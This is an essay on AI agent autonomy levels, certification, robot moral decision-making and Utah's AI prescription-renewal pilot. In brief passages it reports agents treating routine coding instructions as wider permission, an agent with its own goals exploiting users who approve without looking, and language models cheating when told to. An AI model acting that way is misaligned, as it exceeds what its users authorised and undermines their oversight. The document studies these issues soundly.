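Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The underlying model, its tools and the computer it works on stay the same throughout, and only the design of the interaction changes.

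| Level | User's role | How the research gets done | Controls the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the work, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | They agree a plan and divide it, so the agent might read reports while the user analyses data | Either can hand work to the other, and both can see progress |
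| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which topics deserve more attention | The user can give detailed feedback and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a login page or needs consent to something consequential | The user can approve or refuse, and can say beforehand what needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report | The user has an emergency off switch |

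Feng and colleagues rated systems available in June 2025, placing Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4.

They argue that developers decide an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, so even a limited agent can work unsupervised on a simple task. They also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background without supervision.

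This helpfully corrects the idea that autonomy just arrives as models improve, but it depends on the agent keeping to the level its developers chose. The OpenAI agents that interpreted routine coding instructions as wider permission operated for a while at a level nobody had chosen. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a related danger at level 4, where a user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears on the screen, and an agent with its own goals could take advantage of that.

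Another difficulty is that the "user" in this framework can be an AI agent as well as a person. A medical program that acts only when a chatbot calls on it is at level 1, even if no person is watching the chatbot. A low level therefore guarantees human involvement only if the user is human.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, should certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The certifier would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. Each certificate would hold only for a given model, set of tools and setting. A developer that gave its agent access to a database would have to apply again,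 although the certifier might approve a minor change quickly.

Other developers could use the certificates to decide which agents will work well together. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people could hardly steer or audit it. Certificates could also guide safety testing. Testers might concentrate on long-term planning in agents at level 4 or 5, and on how agents at level 2 or 3 decide when to ask for feedback.

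The levels are less reliable as a measure of risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that cannot. If a user can get the same result from the level 4 agent with one simple approval, the two agents carry similar risks. But a safety framework that tests only whether an agent succeeds alone would rate the level 4 agent safer.

The proposed test, an "assisted evaluation", also has a flaw. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, testers repeat the tasks with more and more user involvement until it succeeds, then assign a level according to the help it needed. This works for a capable agent that stops to ask permission, because it will stall when nobody answers. But the test could seriously underrate the autonomy of an incompetent agent that never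 asks. That agent would fail the early rounds and might receive a low level, although in ordinary use it would carry on without anyone's involvement. The test partly measures self-sufficiency, whereas the certificate is supposed to limit self-directedness, so a certifier would have to check separately what an agent does when it is failing and no one has intervened.

### The case against levels

In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the retired officers, technologists and academics on the task force unanimously considered such definitions irrelevant to the real problems. They complained mainly that people had turned Sheridan's list into a development plan, assuming that a vehicle operated at one level and that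 each level was technically harder to reach than the one before. A military mission consists of many functions that change as it proceeds and often run at the same time, and people and computers may divide each one differently. For instance, a drone might hold its own altitude while one person studies its video and another decides where to send it next.

Among other objections, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that it is often unclear which of two machines is higher on the scale. If one hospital robot plans its own route but asks before opening a door, while another follows a fixed route but opens any door it reaches, neither is clearly more autonomous. A single scale also has no good place for a machine that is low in self-sufficiency but high in self-directedness, like the thermostat left alone in Antarctica.

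They also object to treating different kinds of work as interchangeable. When designers move a task from a person to a machine, the person acquires new work, such as checking what the machine has done. A list of levels makes it look as if nothing else changes. The levels also concern how work is divided, whereas people who work well together support one another's performance too. Two colleagues who have divided a job fairly may still do it badly if neither tells the other about a delay.

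Some industries have tried levels and given them up. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that first defined levels of cockpit automation as a rigid hierarchy. After some experience, several of these airlines decided that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, so the airlines revised their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suited the situation. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, the software architect Clinton Chapman asked whether anyone found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes.

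The four-function model may avoid most of these objections, which concern a single scale, since an airline, for example, could rate each cockpit feature separately. Jamieson and Skraaning consider this approach but warn that as the ratings become more detailed and begin to vary with circumstances, they risk describing only one particular arrangement. Designers then lose the general predictions that were the reason for having levels. The basic difficulty seems to be that a full profile accurately captures what a single number leaves out, but is hard to rank against another profile.

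### Designing for teamwork

Bradshaw's co-author Matthew Johnson and other colleagues developed an alternative called coactive design. They ask designers to begin with how the person and the machine depend on each other during the work, and to support this interdependence in three ways. Observability means each can see the relevant parts of what the other is doing and has detected. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does next.

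Walking robots are a simple example. Johnson's group at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition worked on a humanoid robot for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition in disaster response. Suppose such a robot has to cross a heap of rubble. It will be very slow if an operator places every foot by hand, but if it plans and carries out the whole walk itself, it may fall when its software misidentifies a loose brick as solid ground.

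In a coactive design, the operator marks a destination, and the robot plans its footsteps and displays them on an image of the terrain before it moves. The operator can also see which surfaces the robot has classed as firm. If one footstep is on loose brick, the operator moves only that footstep.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale this is about level 5, because the robot proposes a plan and a person approves it. But a robot that displayed only the words "Walk to the door?" and two buttons would also be at level 5. Its operator couldn't notice the brick, and could only approve or refuse the entire walk. The scale leaves out much of what makes one design better than the other.

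Coactive design is also limited because it needs a person with the time and knowledge to use what the machine displays, which some tasks don't allow. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers among the devices that have to act before anyone could intervene. People instead have to design and test these devices carefully beforehand and monitor how they perform in use.

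Shneiderman also objects to the ten levels, but because they make human control and automation look like opposites. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should often aim for a high degree of both. A surgical robot, for example, can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control over an incision. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Its designers believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it.

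The two dimensions are independent only when they concern different parts of a task. When a surgeon decides where to cut and a robot steadies the blade, the four-function model classes this as little automation of the choice and a lot of automation of the action. If the robot's choice of where to cut conflicts with the surgeon's, one has to override the other, so more control for one means less for the other. Shneiderman also maintains that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners". This matters less for the design of the footstep display, which he could accept as a good tool, than for who is responsible for a fall, since people don't expect a tool to share the blame.

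### What levels are good for

David Kaber defends levels, with some criticisms, in the paper that opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue was about whether research methods were falling behind the rapid development of automated vehicles. Kaber accepts that experiments on levels have had inconsistent results. But Jamieson and Skraaning report that he would make the levels more precise rather than drop them, because they are convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer designers.

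Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the four-function model he helped create. He combines its stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which rises as a machine does more of a function or takes on later functions such as choosing and acting. The theory is that a higher degree improves results while the automation works but worsens them when it fails and a person has to take over. Wickens argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

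Jamieson and Skraaning are unconvinced. They doubt that a model can be handy if it predicts poorly, and they point out that the approach has had about 65 years to improve. In their view, the few experiments with professionals doing complex work, such as airline pilots and nuclear plant operators, give it little support. They also found no useful guidance in the research on levels when they worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether the crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all, and whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation.

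Sheridan defends the 1978 list by saying it was never meant to guide design, and Shneiderman quotes him as surprised at how seriously people took it. That defence is fair for the list, but it does not cover the 2000 model, which Sheridan co-authored, because that model does offer a basis for deciding what to automate and to what extent. Kaber's argument that nothing better exists is also weak where safety is at stake. A designer who knows that no reliable prediction is available will probably build a prototype and test it, but one who has a table of levels might decide from it that they don't need to.

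Levels work much better as a shared vocabulary. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to 36 systems in which a person and a program explore data together, and found only five of the levels in use. In 20 of the systems, the program offered the person a few options. In the most automated arrangement, the program acted and then informed the person. Researchers can see from this which arrangements others have neglected. In the interviews with workers, people's wishes for the first three functions were spread over the whole range of levels, which would have been hard to report without a scale.

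Law is another reasonable use for a scale, because a legal boundary can be useful without predicting anything. A hospital could require level 5 for opioids, so that a robot may prepare a dose but may not hand it over until a nurse approves. Staff would know what was required, and an inspector could check the records. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the standard levels of driving automation as a simplified abstraction that stakeholders agreed on. This is a serious criticism of a scientific theory, but many legal categories are also negotiated simplifications, including the voting age. Negotiated boundaries can still omit important things. The driving levels, for example, exclude automatic emergency braking. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, also have governance and accountability in mind when they classify systems by both automation and technical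 autonomy.

A rule of this kind works best when it specifies both the level of autonomy and the decision it applies to. "The robot operates at level 5" leaves open whether the nurse must approve the dose, the time or the route to the bedroom. The rule must also define approval, because otherwise a nurse who presses "yes" two hundred times a day without looking would satisfy it.

Levels are a poor guide to danger. A garden sprinkler that waters the lawn and then sends its owner a message is at level 7, while a weapon that fires when a soldier approves the shot is at level 5. The scale doesn't measure what a machine can damage or how often it goes wrong, and both are needed to decide how closely to supervise it.

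## How can an agent decide in situations its designers did not foresee?

When designers cannot list every situation in advance, they have to give the agent a method for deciding what to do. The agent also needs a way to weigh the damage it could do against the chance of doing it. In the model that Idskes proposes, the agent starts with a solid representation of its environment and uses it to anticipate several possible futures. It then selects the most desirable one and decides how to reach it, making moral decisions where its choices affect people.

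Decision theory, the study of rational choice, offers a standard way to make these steps precise.

### A refused tablet

In an invented case with invented numbers, a nurse has left a robot to decide what to do if a patient refuses his evening tablet, and he refuses it. The robot can accept his refusal or call a nurse. Missing one dose is usually harmless, but for this patient it has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous.

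The robot represents two possible states, "harmless" and "dangerous", with a probability for each. Two actions and two states make four possible futures, and someone has given each a number for how bad it would be.

| Action | Cost if the missed dose is harmless (probability 0.9) | Cost if it is dangerous (probability 0.1) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Call a nurse | 8 | 5 | 7.7 |

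Calling a nurse has drawbacks even when it is the right decision, because it takes up the nurse's time and overrides what the patient has just said. It is worse when the missed dose is harmless, because the intrusion then achieves nothing. The table is also based on the assumption that the nurse can prevent the harm.

The expected cost of an action *a* is

EC(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × C(*a*, *s*), summed over every state *s*.

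For each action, the robot multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Accepting has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, and calling has one of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7, so the robot calls.

Idskes requires agents to deal with uncertainty, so it is fairer to read the method as weighing how desirable each future is by how likely it is than as simply selecting the most desirable one, as a literal reading suggests. Under the literal reading, the robot would instead accept the refusal and ignore the one-in-ten chance of serious harm, because the best of the four futures is the one in which it accepts and the missed dose is harmless, with a penalty of 0.

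Now suppose the robot can take the patient's blood pressure before deciding. A reassuring reading has a probability of 0.8 if the missed dose is harmless and 0.2 if it is dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state after an observation *o*:

P(*s* | *o*) = P(*o* | *s*) × P(*s*) / P(*o*)

This means a state becomes more probable if the observation is more likely in that state than in the alternatives. Here the reading is reassuring, so the probability of danger becomes 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.027.

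Let *p* be the probability of danger. Accepting the refusal has an expected loss of 100*p*, and calling has an expected loss of 8(1 − *p*) + 5*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 8/103, or about 0.078. Here *p* is 0.027, which is below this threshold, so the robot accepts the refusal. A worrying reading would have raised *p* to about 0.31, and the robot would have called.

The robot can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to take the reading at all. Its average loss per refusal is about 3.8 with the reading and 7.7 without it, so using the blood pressure cuff is worthwhile as long as bothering the patient counts as a loss of less than about 3.9.

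### States that nobody listed

The calculation works well for new combinations of familiar facts. A different drug or patient, or an unusual reading, changes the numbers, and the robot can work out a response that no designer wrote down. The calculation works poorly when a possibility is missing from the model.

Suppose the patient refuses the tablet because he is having a stroke and cannot swallow. The robot considers only two states, both about the missed dose, so a reassuring blood pressure reading leads it to accept the refusal. More observations will not help, because under Bayes' rule a state that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

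Designers can reduce this problem by reserving some probability for "something else" and having the robot call a person when none of the listed states explains what it observes. They would still have to decide how bad the unlisted possibility might be, and how unusual an evening must be before the robot treats it as "something else". Misselhorn's *Artificial Moral Agents* describes a general form of this difficulty, which philosophers call the frame problem. Almost any new information could turn out to matter, and there seems to be no strict general rule for deciding what is relevant.

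### Does the agent need an explicit model?

Some engineers would object that a machine can act well without any of these probabilities. *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence* reports that advocates of purely reactive systems have claimed that intelligence needs no explicit, predictive model of the world. Some researchers also doubt that such models are useful, because a realistic one might be too complex to search exhaustively. Much recent machine learning relies on implicit anticipation, in which a network learns to respond to what is coming without a separate component that lists possible futures. An end-to-end driving system such as FSD Supervised is a challenge to Idskes because it learns in this way to turn what its cameras record into driving.

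The objection is correct about behaviour. In the example, a robot with one rule, "accept the refusal if the reading is reassuring and otherwise call", would do exactly what the calculating robot does. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, notes that expected utility theory does not normally require an agent to deliberate explicitly. The theory also covers agents whose choices have the best expected results, however they arrive at them. (Utility measures how good an outcome is, so maximising expected utility means minimising expected loss.)

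The systems can behave differently when circumstances change. If the patient starts taking a drug that raises the harm assigned to a dangerous missed dose from 100 to 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.008. The calculating robot will then call a nurse even after a reassuring reading. The robot with the rule will keep accepting refusals until someone rewrites the rule. A learned system might adjust correctly if its training included enough similar changes, but that is hard to know beforehand.

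An explicit model is also easier to question, because an inspector can find the 100 in the table and ask who chose it. In an end-to-end system, the comparable judgement lies in the training examples and the score that training rewards, and nobody can find it by inspecting the finished network. Idskes's demand for a solid representation is therefore too strong a condition for acting well, but it is more convincing as a condition for *justifiable* decisions, which are Idskes's stated goal.

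### The costs are moral judgements

A clinical trial could establish how often a missed dose is dangerous, but not how large the penalty for an unnecessary call should be. Setting it at 8 means weighing the patient's wish to be left alone and the nurse's time against a risk to his health, and people can reasonably disagree about that. If someone who cares more about the patient's privacy raises the penalty to 12, the expected penalty for calling without a reading becomes 11.3 and the robot accepts the refusal, although the medical facts are the same.

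Designers may make such judgements without noticing. Misselhorn gives the example of a driving program whose technical parameters favour its passengers' safety. This shifts risk onto more vulnerable people on the road, even if the designers never state that in the code.

Using expected cost at all is also a moral choice. Thoma describes a case in which one of two people must suffer a harm that would be equally bad for either. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just picking one of them, but the two procedures appear equivalent under expected utility theory because their expected results are equal.

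### Rules and vetoes

One way to build in moral judgement is to write down what the machine may not do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It checks the proposal against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's rules, each written as a logical formula. If the attack would break any prohibition, or if no rule requires it, the governor blocks it and reports the reason. Otherwise it compares weapons and release points to limit the harm to bystanders.

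Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone's software found enemy soldiers at a funeral and proposed attacking them. The governor matched the cemetery to a rule protecting cultural property and blocked the attack. In another test, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point that spared both buildings but could have killed the people in the taxi.

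Whether or not such an attack would be lawful, the taxi example shows that rules had not removed the need to trade lives against military aims. The governor took the acceptable amount of harm from a table whose values its designers described as purely hypothetical. It also depended on the drone recognising what was on the ground, which the designers assumed would become possible, so it could not protect a funeral that the drone's sensors mistook for a military parade.

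Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the US Defense Department would use the design. In an interview with Robohub, he said he believed the same framework could apply to service robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor to help manage relationships such as those between patients and caregivers. A simple veto suits care less well than combat, because a drone that holds its fire usually avoids its worst possible mistake, while a care robot that does nothing when a patient refuses a tablet has in effect accepted the refusal.

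### Principles learned from cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson start from particular cases on which ethicists agree and have a program work out the principle behind them. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, they base their theory on *prima facie* duties, which are binding unless a stronger duty overrides them.

In one example, a patient refuses medication and a robot must decide whether to notify an overseer. Each action gets a score for how far it satisfies or violates each duty. Notifying scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting the patient's autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. Ethicists judge that preventing harm matters more in this case, so notifying is right. The program subtracts the scores for not notifying from those for notifying and records the result as (2, −2). It then looks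 for the most general principle that fits every case in a set of such cases.

For medication reminders, the program learned that notifying is preferable if it meets any of three conditions:

- It is at least one degree better at preventing harm.
- It is at least three degrees better at benefiting the patient.
- It is at most one degree worse for autonomy, at most one degree worse for harm and at most three degrees worse for benefit.

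The refusal above meets the condition about harm. Suppose instead that the patient refuses a vitamin tablet, and that notifying would be one degree better for his benefit but two degrees worse for his autonomy. None of the conditions holds, so the robot accepts the refusal, even if no ethicist considered a case involving vitamins.

*Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson and Anderson, lists seven duties for an eldercare robot, including preventing harm, honouring commitments and staying ready for work. The robot ranks its possible actions by a learned principle and performs the highest-ranked one. The duty scores change with circumstances, so charging the battery can be the best action at noon but the wrong one when a resident needs a nurse. The Andersons put a prototype on a Nao robot and later worked with Vincent Berenz to run the method on both a simulated and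 a real robot, as *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) reports.

The robot can explain a choice by citing the condition that decided it and the cases behind that condition, which is a great advantage of this approach. But the scores don't represent probability separately. A 0.1 chance of danger and a 0.027 chance would each have to be converted to a whole-number degree of harm, and this conversion could determine the choice before the principle is applied. The robot also cannot use the principle to weigh a consideration that has no score, such as whether a visitor will overhear the reminder.

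Anderson and Anderson test their principles by comparing the machine's answers with an ethicist's, and they expect ethicists to agree on most of the decisions that such robots will face. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons would not let the robots operate. This condition is stricter than it may seem, because thoughtful people disagree about questions such as whether to override a competent patient's refusal.

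### Judgement learned by large models

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further to give acceptable responses. Nobody has to list the duties or the states beforehand, which is a serious advantage in an uncontrolled environment. If the patient says that the tablet "looks different tonight", a language model may recognise that the pharmacy could have sent the wrong drug, a possibility that neither the robot's table nor the Andersons' scores include.

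Recent evidence about how reliably such models use this knowledge is less encouraging. In the 2025 experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models usually cheated when told to, though less often when a charity would lose money, which may reflect some sensitivity to harm. The OpenAI agents that took routine instructions as wider permission were newer and more capable, but evidently still could not reliably judge what their users had authorised.

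Misselhorn calls methods that learn morality from examples "bottom-up" and methods that apply principles "top-down". She argues that bottom-up systems are hard to predict and explain, and would restrict them to strictly controlled laboratories. Developers have not followed this advice. FSD Supervised drives on public roads, and it learned largely from examples how much space to leave a cyclist, which involves a judgement about acceptable risk.

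A philosophical objection comes from virtue ethics, which judges character and motives as well as actions. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (*phronesis* is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom) argues that a machine might act as a virtuous driver would but not for the right reasons, because it only infers patterns of behaviour and lacks the necessary experience. Reasons matter in unforeseen situations, even if a passenger might reasonably care more about whether the car brakes than why. A driver who slows down because children are fragile will slow down for a child in a cardboard robot costume, while a system that has learned to slow down for a certain shape might not. One can test for this difference without settling whether machines have experiences.

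The top-down route also has difficulties. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, raises problems with using normative ethical theories in machine design and proposes a framework based on virtue instead. In hybrid methods, designers fix a framework of values and the system learns to apply it in context. Misselhorn considers these methods promising but still at an early stage. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, an explicit ban reduced cheating. This gives the hybrid idea some support, because the ban specified what was wrong and the model only had to recognise it.

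### Whose values should the agent follow?

All of these methods need values from somebody. Thoma's "moral proxy problem" is the question of whom an artificial agent decides for. The agent might stand in for a low-level agent, such as its user or the nurse it replaces, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls thousands of machines at once. Thoma shows that this choice greatly affects what a machine should do when outcomes are uncertain.

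In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a system that maximises expected lives saved will choose it. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three were 34%, the second option would still save more people on average (1.02), but few would blame a coordinator who chose the certain rescue.

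A designer faces a different choice, because the same program will decide many such cases. Over a hundred independent emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Always choosing the certain rescue will therefore almost certainly save fewer people, even though that caution seemed reasonable in a single case.

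Thoma's driving case has the same structure. A self-driving car can either stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes would kill about 200.

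The refused tablet raises the same conflict when the reading is reassuring. If the robots accept every refusal over 1,000 such evenings, about 27 missed doses will be dangerous, at a total cost of about 2,700. If they call every time, the total is about 7,900. A company that accepted the costs in the table would therefore have its robots accept the refusals. But the patient is considering only one evening, and might gladly put up with an unnecessary call to avoid a small chance of disaster.

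Thoma thinks both perspectives have drawbacks. Taking the users' perspective respects reasonable disagreement, and designers could let people choose their own attitude to risk. If a designer does not know a user's attitude, adopting the most cautious reasonable one is an attractive rule. But the total harm will then almost certainly be greater. Taking the perspective of designers or regulators reduces the total, but it gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and it may produce choices that the people affected would reject even after careful thought.

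The argument for the designer's perspective assumes that the cases are independent, which is a strong assumption for machines that run the same software. If every car in a fleet underestimates the speed of vehicles approaching from behind, the errors will not average out, and the "almost certain" benefit of changing lanes could become a large loss. A regulator therefore has reason to be cautious about the estimates, even if it should be neutral about the risks once they are known.

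### Asking the public

Surveys are another possible source of values. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents. Each scene offered two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three passengers, and players chose the one they found preferable. The scenes varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, their social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

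The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Among the 492,921 people who answered questions about themselves, age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference and did not reverse any of the general preferences. Countries differed more, falling into three broad clusters that diverged substantially on some preferences, so a manufacturer that wanted to follow public opinion would have to decide which countries' preferences to use.

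The agent would also have to decide whether to follow public preferences at all. German ethical rules from 2017 prohibit distinguishing between people by age or other personal features in such accidents, which conflicts with the strong public preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues warn regulators to expect a backlash when a car kills children in a dilemma, but do not conclude that regulators must follow the public's preference. Misselhorn adds that a person might decide in an emergency to save a child rather than an elderly person, but a law requiring every car to do so looks like age discrimination. Thoma's distinction applies here too, since a choice that is acceptable for one driver may not be acceptable as a policy.

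The survey is of limited use to designers for most driving. Its respondents were people who visited a website, not a representative sample of each country. They also knew exactly who would die, whereas a real car has to act on probabilities. Their answers do not show how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable for a shorter journey.

Misselhorn's own answer depends on the setting. In public places such as roads, law should govern the machine's moral choices. A care system that affects one person could learn how that person weighs privacy against health, and act as a moral prosthesis that lets them live at home by their own standards. She limits this to people who can make basic decisions about their own lives. The idea is attractive, but few decisions in a home affect only one person. The 8 in the robot's table includes the nurse's time, and it is not obvious that the patient should decide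 how much that time counts.

### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

An artificial moral agent is a machine that can make moral decisions and act on them. In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue for functional morality, the capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges. Misselhorn explains that functional morality does not require consciousness or free will, and does not make the machine responsible for what it does. It has two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations, and a machine can have one without much of the other. An autopilot, for example, is highly autonomous but has little moral sensitivity.

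The argument for such agents starts from unpredictability. The designers of a care robot cannot anticipate every refusal, just as the programmers of a chess computer cannot anticipate every move it will make. If the machine will face moral problems that nobody has decided in advance, it should be able to recognise them. Misselhorn gives the example of a prototype robot vacuum that takes account of ladybirds in its path. She does not consider such machines inevitable, because people will need them only if they choose to use autonomous systems in certain settings.

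*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) distinguishes being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog works among frail people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, operates where lives are at stake, but the human operator still makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that designers should prevent harm by making machines safe, as they do by putting guards on lawnmowers, and should deal with unpredictability by restricting where a machine works. AlphaGo's moves are hard to predict, but this is harmless because it only plays Go.

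They also worry that people who hand over moral decisions will lose the ability to make them well. They propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, but would let academic research continue.

For the refused tablet, this view favours the nurse's earlier instruction, "if he says no, call me". The robot then needs no table of how bad each outcome is. On the invented numbers, the instruction does worse, at 7.7 per refusal instead of 3.8, because the nurse gets many unnecessary calls. A care company might well accept this to keep the decision with a nurse. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right to put the burden of proof on those who want to build moral agents, who would have to show here that the robot's discretion is worth more than keeping the decision with a nurse.

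Calling the nurse works only if she answers the phone, since waiting for her can also harm the patient. Restricting the context is easy for a program that plays Go and much harder for a machine meant to work in homes or streets. The moratorium also has a loophole, as Misselhorn points out. A company can sell a car that makes moral trade-offs without advertising it as a moral agent, and the relevant algorithms may be trade secrets. Requiring companies to disclose such trade-offs would be more useful than stopping them from using the word "ethical".

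Misselhorn proposes that moral machines should promote human autonomy, that they should not make decisions about human life and death, and that humans must always take responsibility in a substantial sense. The rule about life and death is the hardest to apply. Nearly every driving decision carries some small chance of killing someone, and accepting someone's refusal to take a tablet may too. Taken literally, the rule would forbid machines from making either decision. If it covers only decisions above some level of risk, someone has to choose that level.

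### What remains for the designers

Idskes suggests that designers fulfil their moral responsibility by using the model of autonomy. This seems partly right. Designers neglect a duty if they send a machine into a home that cannot weigh harm to the people there, and a model that records its estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome would be lets others examine its decisions. But designers are also responsible for choosing the machine's values and overseeing what it does. Who should answer for harm afterwards is a separate question.

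They cannot leave this second duty to a model. Misselhorn thinks that programmers may bear the main responsibility, because their algorithms determine what the system does, and that it would be unfair for a user to take on all of it by pressing a button. Thoma raises a further difficulty in dividing responsibility. It seems unfair to blame designers alone for the extra deaths across the fleet if they build cautious cars to suit their users, or to blame an owner if designers build cars that minimise total deaths and the owner would never have endorsed that choice. Designers therefore have to decide whose perspective to build into the machine before they can say what a good decision would be.

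Designers also have to keep checking the numbers they give the robot. Suppose the true chance that a missed dose is dangerous is 0.3, but the designers have entered 0.1. After a reassuring reading, the true chance is about 0.097, which is still above the threshold, so the robot should call. Instead, it follows its model correctly, calculates 0.027 and accepts the refusal. To discover the mistake, the company would have to follow up the refusals its robots had accepted and find out what happened to the patients.

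## What decisions do machines make in healthcare?

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot, instead of a doctor's office, to renew some of their prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents this as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the United States. Doctronic, the company that runs the chatbot, charges $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

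### What Utah has delegated

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks them against Surescripts, a network of pharmacy records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. If it determines that a renewal is appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

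Much of this is closed delegation. The agreement fixes the questions and a list of about 190 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and any change to treatment, and patients must see a clinician, in person or remotely, after a limited number of renewals. The open part is judging whether a particular patient can safely keep taking a drug. If a patient reports feeling faint on blood-pressure tablets, a doctor can lower the dose, but the software can only renew the prescription or pass the case on.

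The software must pass a case to a physician if the case falls outside the guidelines, is clinically complex, contains conflicting information, suggests that the drug may be causing complications, or involves a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that an AI issued the renewal, can refer it to one. But most of the automatic triggers work only if the software detects the problem. If it can't identify the patient or read the label, the patient gets an email address for technical support, which is little help if they are running out of tablets.

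### How physician review shrinks

Press accounts of the pilot's phases differ. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar account. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. Under the signed agreement, the count is of patients across all drugs rather than renewals in each class, and physicians review every decision in the second phase.

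| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The director of the state's AI office can amend these terms in writing, which might explain the other versions. Even after Doctronic reaches 250 patients, officials require it to show consistent safety before it leaves the first phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot was still in that phase in July, when Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon.

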